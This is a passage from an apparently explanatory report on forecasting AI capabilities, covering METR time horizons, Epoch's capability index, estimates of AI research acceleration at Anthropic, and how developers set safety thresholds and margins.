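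Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no Llama 2 model of that size to test the prediction. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

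Nobody fully understands why fine-tuning moves the jump. Berti and colleagues note that it might bring out an ability the model already has or speed up the learning of a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms already in the network, which favours the first explanation. If that is right, a developer should treat a successful fine-tuning experiment as evidence about the current model as well as a forecast about the next one, because anyone who can fine-tune the current model can already obtain the capability.

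The method also needs a training set for the task. To test whether a model can break into networks, for example, the developer would have to collect hundreds of worked examples of successful attacks. A poor collection could make the capability look further away than it is.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

Wu and Lo explained flat scores by opposite trends on easy and hard questions, which cancel out below the jump. They also use those trends to forecast the jump, with a procedure they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

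1. Take only the models below the jump, and rank the questions by how well these models do on them.
2. Split the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
3. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using their variant of the Brier score, and extend both to larger models.
4. Average the two curves, and convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

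Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise on MMLU, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich captured. Slice-and-Sandwich also did better on the Persian question-answering task.

These successes are weaker than they seem, because Wu and Lo identified the jump by eye from the full results and then chose which models to leave out. A real forecaster wouldn't know where to set the cutoff. For MMLU, they used models below about 3.2 × 10²² operations. The same curves failed with a cutoff of 2 × 10²² but worked with one of 1.3 × 10²², which suggests that the result depends partly on noise. The result also depends on the degree of the polynomials they fitted. They used degree 5 for easy questions and degree 2 for hard ones, and higher degrees forecast badly.

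The warning may also come late, because performance on easy questions starts to recover at roughly the same scale as the overall score jumps. The forecast therefore relies on a polynomial to predict a recovery that has barely begun.

Some of the "easy" questions may be ones that small models happened to get right. One of the easiest in MMLU asks how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models assigned a 44 percent probability to the correct answer, "90%", which was also option A. If a question looked easy because of a bias, for example toward the first option, performance on it would fall as larger models lost that bias. Sorting questions by difficulty could then produce part of the decline on easy questions.

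So far, the procedure is limited to multiple-choice tests. Wu and Lo tried two continuous scores for a word-unscrambling task, but both were poor indicators of whether the whole answer was right.

### What no test covers

A test can cover the right capability and still miss the prompts that bring it out. If one query in 100,000 triggers a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 queries has a 1 percent chance of including such a query, while a service that handles a million will almost certainly receive one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of the behaviour for each test query and extrapolates to far larger numbers of queries. The extrapolation relies on future queries resembling those in the test, which is least likely when a new capability attracts new uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly forecasts risk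 on unseen queries, but its test split one set of 7,725 queries, so the forecast covered only about 2.3 times as many queries as the data used to make it.

All these methods start from a task that somebody has already thought of. Repeated sampling needs a way to recognise success, fine-tuning needs examples, and sorting needs questions with known answers. Watching for precursors inside the network has the same limit, because Howe's forecasts work only for named capabilities whose mechanism researchers understand. In the game Craftax, someone who had prepared only a test of fighting would have recorded a decline and missed that the agents had learned to enter a dungeon.

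## Forecasting capabilities by calendar date

Scaling laws and precursors can indicate which model will have a capability, but not when anyone will build that model. To forecast dates, researchers score each new model on a common scale, plot the scores against release dates, and extend the trend. The trend reflects everything that drives progress, including money, data and new methods, so forecasters don't need to predict each of these separately. However, they must assume that the combined effect will stay steady.

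METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The research group Epoch AI instead combines scores from many benchmarks into one index.

### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR observed that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence. If so, the time a task takes a person should predict whether a model can do it.

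METR's later task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

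ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The calculation doesn't include the time the model takes.

OpenAI's GPT-5 can serve as an example. METR gave it a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures determine the whole curve, with β at about 0.56:

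| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail some two-hour tasks and complete some longer ones. The 80 percent figure is less trustworthy than the 50 percent one. METR (2026) explains that a single curve has to fit both short and long tasks. A model that improves only on long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80 percent horizon.

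Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the later growth in horizons overstates how much models improved.

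Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same because the line on a logarithmic plot would move up without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. An error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

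An error in recorded task times that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest engineers, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent models have longer horizons than it reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Capability indexes

An index needs no human times. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, from the scores alone, by a technique called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index built from mathematics questions:

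P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The constant a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same technique to many benchmarks.

Suppose a is 1 throughout, and model A scores 73 percent on an easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one. The formula then puts A's ability one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. If model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 percent, its ability is two units above A's, and the formula predicts that it would score 95 percent on the easy benchmark.

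An index can compare models that have no benchmarks in common, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks. It also remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate, because new ones can replace them.

Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Progress between those two models averaged about 18 points a year. Epoch AI's published score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 154, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the same rate, that interval spans more than four months of progress.

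### How fast the trends have run

METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to its announcement of the enlarged task set (METR, 2026). Growth has since accelerated. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated shorter doubling times for the two most recent years. METR's latest figure is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

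| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The horizon would have to double another 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take 27 months at the original doubling rate and 14 months at the latest one.

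The starting point is just as uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower, so even someone who knew the doubling time was exactly 3.6 months could misplace the model on the trend by as much as 13 months. The interval is wide because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

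Epoch AI found an earlier break in its own index. Growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, making it almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. Both breaks came around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

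To test whether these breaks were real, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. On three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

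The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A date extrapolated from them may not apply to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November update, METR found models weaker on tasks that need judgement.

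Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly finds that curves that fit past time horizons equally well give very different forecasts.

In an invented example, one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every four months indefinitely. Another expects the next doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10 percent less time than the one before. After a year, their forecasts differ by about 30 percent, too little for METR's measurements to detect. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 7,000, and at 40 months the second forecast becomes infinite.

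### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

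Their main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then:

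| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI doing research that people would otherwise have done.

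Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up its competitors. The published index supports the claim that progress accelerated, but provides little evidence about the cause.

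Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace, and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times that pace is too wide to establish whether the company has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so algorithmic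 progress rises with the square root of researchers' work. Tripling it would take nine times the work.

Cotra allows that doubling the pace of progress could take a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits that estimate. But in April 2026, when staff reported a speed-up of about four times, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40 times. Anthropic's estimate is therefore about four times Cotra's, so staff reports are poor evidence of the pace of progress.

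### Where the break falls

To measure an acceleration, an analyst has to choose when the faster period begins. Anthropic tried two starting points after it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the announcement, gives the results:

| Break placed at | Index points a year before | Index points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
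| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, because it is estimated from a long series of models. The later slope more than doubles, because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and nearly determines the slope by itself. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the later slope would have been roughly half as steep. An analyst who chooses the break after seeing the data will also tend to place it just before the biggest jump, and so overestimate the acceleration.

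The article considers what would happen if the faster pace continued, which it treats as unlikely. It converts the jump in the index into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, then assumes that the horizon doubles every month. By the end of 2026, models would then complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The article calls the jump a probable outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, scored only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above it. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is also much longer than the one month assumed in the scenario.

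Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier, so it does not rule out a lasting acceleration. However, Mythos Preview may have raised the scores once without changing how fast they grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support this account, but argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a compromise fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Extrapolating a year ahead from that slope gives noticeably less progress than using METR's 1.9.

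### Why progress sped up

The cause of a break in a trend affects what happens next. If the break came from AI speeding up research, better models should speed it up further, and the trend should keep getting steeper. If a new training method caused the break, progress may continue at the new rate or slow down once developers exhaust the method.

In a comment on METR's report, posted in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the accelerations in AI progress may be explained by a training method, reinforcement learning for reasoning. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such break that year, but they sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, rather than the frontier as a whole doubling its pace twice, as one might expect if reasoning models had caused the first acceleration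 and AI researchers the second. Anthropic may therefore have scaled up this kind of training later than OpenAI did.

METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. The comparison period began in March 2024, so it already included most of OpenAI's faster progress, which would make any later acceleration look smaller. But the figure would also be lower if AI were helping Anthropic's researchers more than researchers at other companies. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80 percent guess applies to the current pace. Reinforcement learning could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI could now be sustaining it.

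A larger training run could explain the jump at Mythos Preview in particular. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations, but notes that this is roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without giving details. These explanations are compatible. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026.

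If reinforcement learning is responsible for the faster pace, that pace could be temporary. If it uses 1 percent of a developer's training compute, the developer can increase that amount fiftyfold by shifting compute from pretraining, without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning uses half, its compute can hardly grow faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months equals the tenfold annual growth that the post reported. The prediction can still come true in 2027.

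### Forecasts that have come due

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software for models to fix. They used release dates to predict the ratings people would give future models in head-to-head comparisons, then used those ratings to predict scores. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026, models in a simple set-up would score 54 percent and the best agents would score 87 percent.

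In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored about 74 percent with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program for running models on the benchmark. The forecast was 6 points too high for the best agents and 20 points too low for the simple set-up. The researchers had expected elaborate software around the model to add 33 points, but by then it added about 7, because the models could do more without it. They had warned that their method left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

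Forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He then expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate was well above that.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. At the time of the forecast, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would pass 80 hours by December. The forecast sensibly extended the earlier trend, with a slight increase in case progress was accelerating.

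Groups of experts have also made forecasts that were too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting on other questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI questions, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. Because the questions are related, a single misjudgement about the pace of AI could have caused all four misses, which makes them weaker evidence than four independent ones.

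### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. AI progress soon fell behind its timeline. Aaron Staley noted in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* that the scenario required a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75 percent. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario's curve for the 80 percent time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes.

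In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the likely arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 for every member of its forecasting team. The team defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. As of August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The largest single reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. The team calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of so much acceleration by then had been less than 4 percent.

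They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing help that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
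| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement among the methods is weaker support than it seems, because they draw on much of the same recent evidence from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will move later. The last method runs the project's model many times with different assumptions and keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. Fewer than one run in 25 matched, so the result depends on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had thought unlikely. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

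A developer can't plan safeguards around a forecast date that moves by a year or more within three months, even if the change is a reasonable response to surprising evidence. Until forecasts have a better track record, a developer would do better to prepare for the early end of the range and treat the central date as a rough guide.

### A scale without a unit

Any claim that AI capabilities are accelerating assumes that each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. On a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, the step from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding could matter more than all later gains.

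The choice of unit can even determine whether progress is accelerating. A horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at four-month intervals is accelerating when measured in hours but growing steadily when measured in doublings. The data can't show which unit better reflects capability. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian measured between 2 and 30 minutes, for example, a doubling requires much less improvement than it does elsewhere.

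The objection applies less to a sudden break. If true capability is a smooth, rising function of the index, converting the index to capability multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But METR compared average slopes over 19 months and over the following year, during which Anthropic's scores rose by dozens of points. The conversion factor can change a great deal over that range of scores, so the estimate of 1.9 describes the index well but may not describe capability.

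The objection does not apply to forecasts of specific results. Predicting that a model will solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified by a given month, or complete half of a fixed set of eight-hour tasks, requires no unit of capability. Claims that a company has made eight months' progress in two, or that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast, do require one. The endpoint of the AI Futures Project's forecast is a choice between human and AI researchers, which can be described without a scale of capability, but most of the forecast's dates come from extending trends whose shape depends on the scale.

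## How developers turn forecasts into capability thresholds

Forecast dates for the same capability can differ by a year or more, but developers have to act anyway. Many have published policies that tie safeguards to capabilities instead of dates. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry overview from the Frontier Model Forum, lists such policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

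### From a feared harm to a rule

A developer starts by naming a harm and working out, usually with outside specialists, what currently prevents it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, covers chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Few people have the skills to make them, so the danger is that a model could supply those skills.

The developer then chooses the level of capability that matters. Anthropic has set two levels for these weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher level if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons whose effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

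The developer sets a warning level below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. The developer also decides what triggers a test, such as a new model or a certain increase in training compute.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that developers often use in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. They first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe. If the new model scores higher, they test it for the particular skills whose absence stops most attackers, such as laboratory technique. If it has those skills too, they simulate much of the attack, for instance by having novices try a harmless version of the task with and without the model's help. During training, developers can get an even earlier hint of the model's capabilities from its perplexity on scientific text.

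A developer whose model reaches the dangerous level must add safeguards or stop. If it is willing to delay release until the safeguards are ready, it hardly needs a forecast, because it can finish the model, test it and then wait. But some dangers begin before release. Thieves can steal a model's parameters as soon as they exist, and the developer's staff may already be using the model to build the next one. Safeguards against these dangers have to be ready before the capability arrives, so the developer needs to forecast when that will be.

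### How wide the margin has to be

The margin has to cover all the progress that models make between passing the warning level and the completion of the safeguards. In the worst case, models pass the warning level just after a test, so the developer doesn't find out until the next one. The test may also underrate the model. This gives

margin = pace × (time between tests + time to build safeguards) + test error

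Suppose a developer considers models dangerous at 170 points on a capability index, and its tests can score a model up to 3 points too low. It expects scores to rise 1.5 points a month, the average pace on Epoch AI's index between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It tests every three months and needs nine months to build safeguards.

Nine months is a realistic time to allow for building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such project. The company set the goal in February 2026, allowed about ten and a half months and finished in seven and a half.

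| Points gained per month | Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Margin | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 149 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 39 | 131 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 33 | 137 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 146 |

If the developer sets its warning level at 149 and progress turns out twice as fast as expected, the safeguards could be six months late. If it sets the level at 131 and progress continues at the expected pace, the safeguards will be ready a year or more before anyone needs them. Which mistake is worse depends on the harm, but if the harm would be catastrophic, the developer should plan for the fastest plausible pace.

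That pace is uncertain. METR's interval for Anthropic's recent acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, which gives margins between 30 and 53 points in this example.

The last two rows show how to narrow the margin without a better forecast. Testing every month narrows it by 6 points, and cutting the building time from nine months to four narrows it by 15. A developer could shorten the building time by starting the slowest parts of the work before any warning.

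The calculation assumes that the dangerous capability improves in step with the index. Any margin of this kind could be too small if the capability appears suddenly or depends on the random seed.

### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Besides its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic's policy has two others. One covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The other covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks. The company revised it twice in 2025, adding harmful manipulation in September.

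All three have a threshold for AI research, which makes them easiest to compare there:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: like giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
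| Main triggers | Three to six months since the last risk report, or a model that is much more capable or poses much greater risks | A planned release of a frontier model, or a major change to a model or its use | Regular testing, or a model with exceptional gains |
| Role of forecasts | An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one | The faster pace must last for several months | A lower alert level is meant to give warning before the next test |
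| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Google DeepMind's alert level comes closest to the margin calculated above. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level and during development at its Critical level. The pace criterion for Critical would give a late warning. OpenAI's example was a generational improvement in four weeks, so three months at that pace would produce about three new generations before the criterion was met. The alternative criterion, a superhuman AI researcher, could give an earlier warning.

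Anthropic's triggers lead to a written risk analysis, not any particular test. The company says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The lack of detail makes the policy easier to adapt to new kinds of models but harder for outsiders to check.

### The EU's forecasting duty

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers for forecasts. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories divide each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models) into measurable tiers. They define the tiers by capability, sometimes together with other measures, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

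Signatories must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. They have to justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Under the Code, they should also apply a safety margin and choose points during development, such as amounts of training compute, at which they will run lighter tests.

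This covers most of what a usable forecast needs, but it can't make the predicted date reliable, as the changes in the AI Futures Project's forecasts show. A signatory could, in good faith, give a date range too wide for deciding when to start building safeguards.

### How Anthropic's policy has changed since 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to design its tests with a sixfold scaling buffer, so that a model would show warning signs well before it became dangerous. A year later, the company admitted in its notes on changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk small because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that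 quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, replaced several fixed rules with more flexible ones and doubled the testing interval to six months. It kept a firm link between thresholds and safeguards. Under the 2025 text, the company could release a model only if it was far enough from the next threshold or if the safeguards required at that threshold were in place. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

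In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower part, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. In its view, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

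The threshold for AI research changed again. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the researcher productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on an updated threshold for AI research. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still the latest as of December 2.

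### The threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Version 3.4 counts progress as twice as fast if one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is that compute grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that pace is two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold.

To meet the threshold, the new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling.

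In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's view of whether it had reached this threshold changed within weeks. Some of the changes appeared in its S-1, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
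|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Original S-1 | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
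| November 10 | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

Anthropic wrote that it had based the final determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. So the system card, which concerns a single model, is compatible with the amendment, which concerns where the company's research is heading.

METR's reviews came out on November 5, between the two amendments. METR had compared the public risk report with a private version. It agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

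The private report expressed more doubt than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Yet the private report also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

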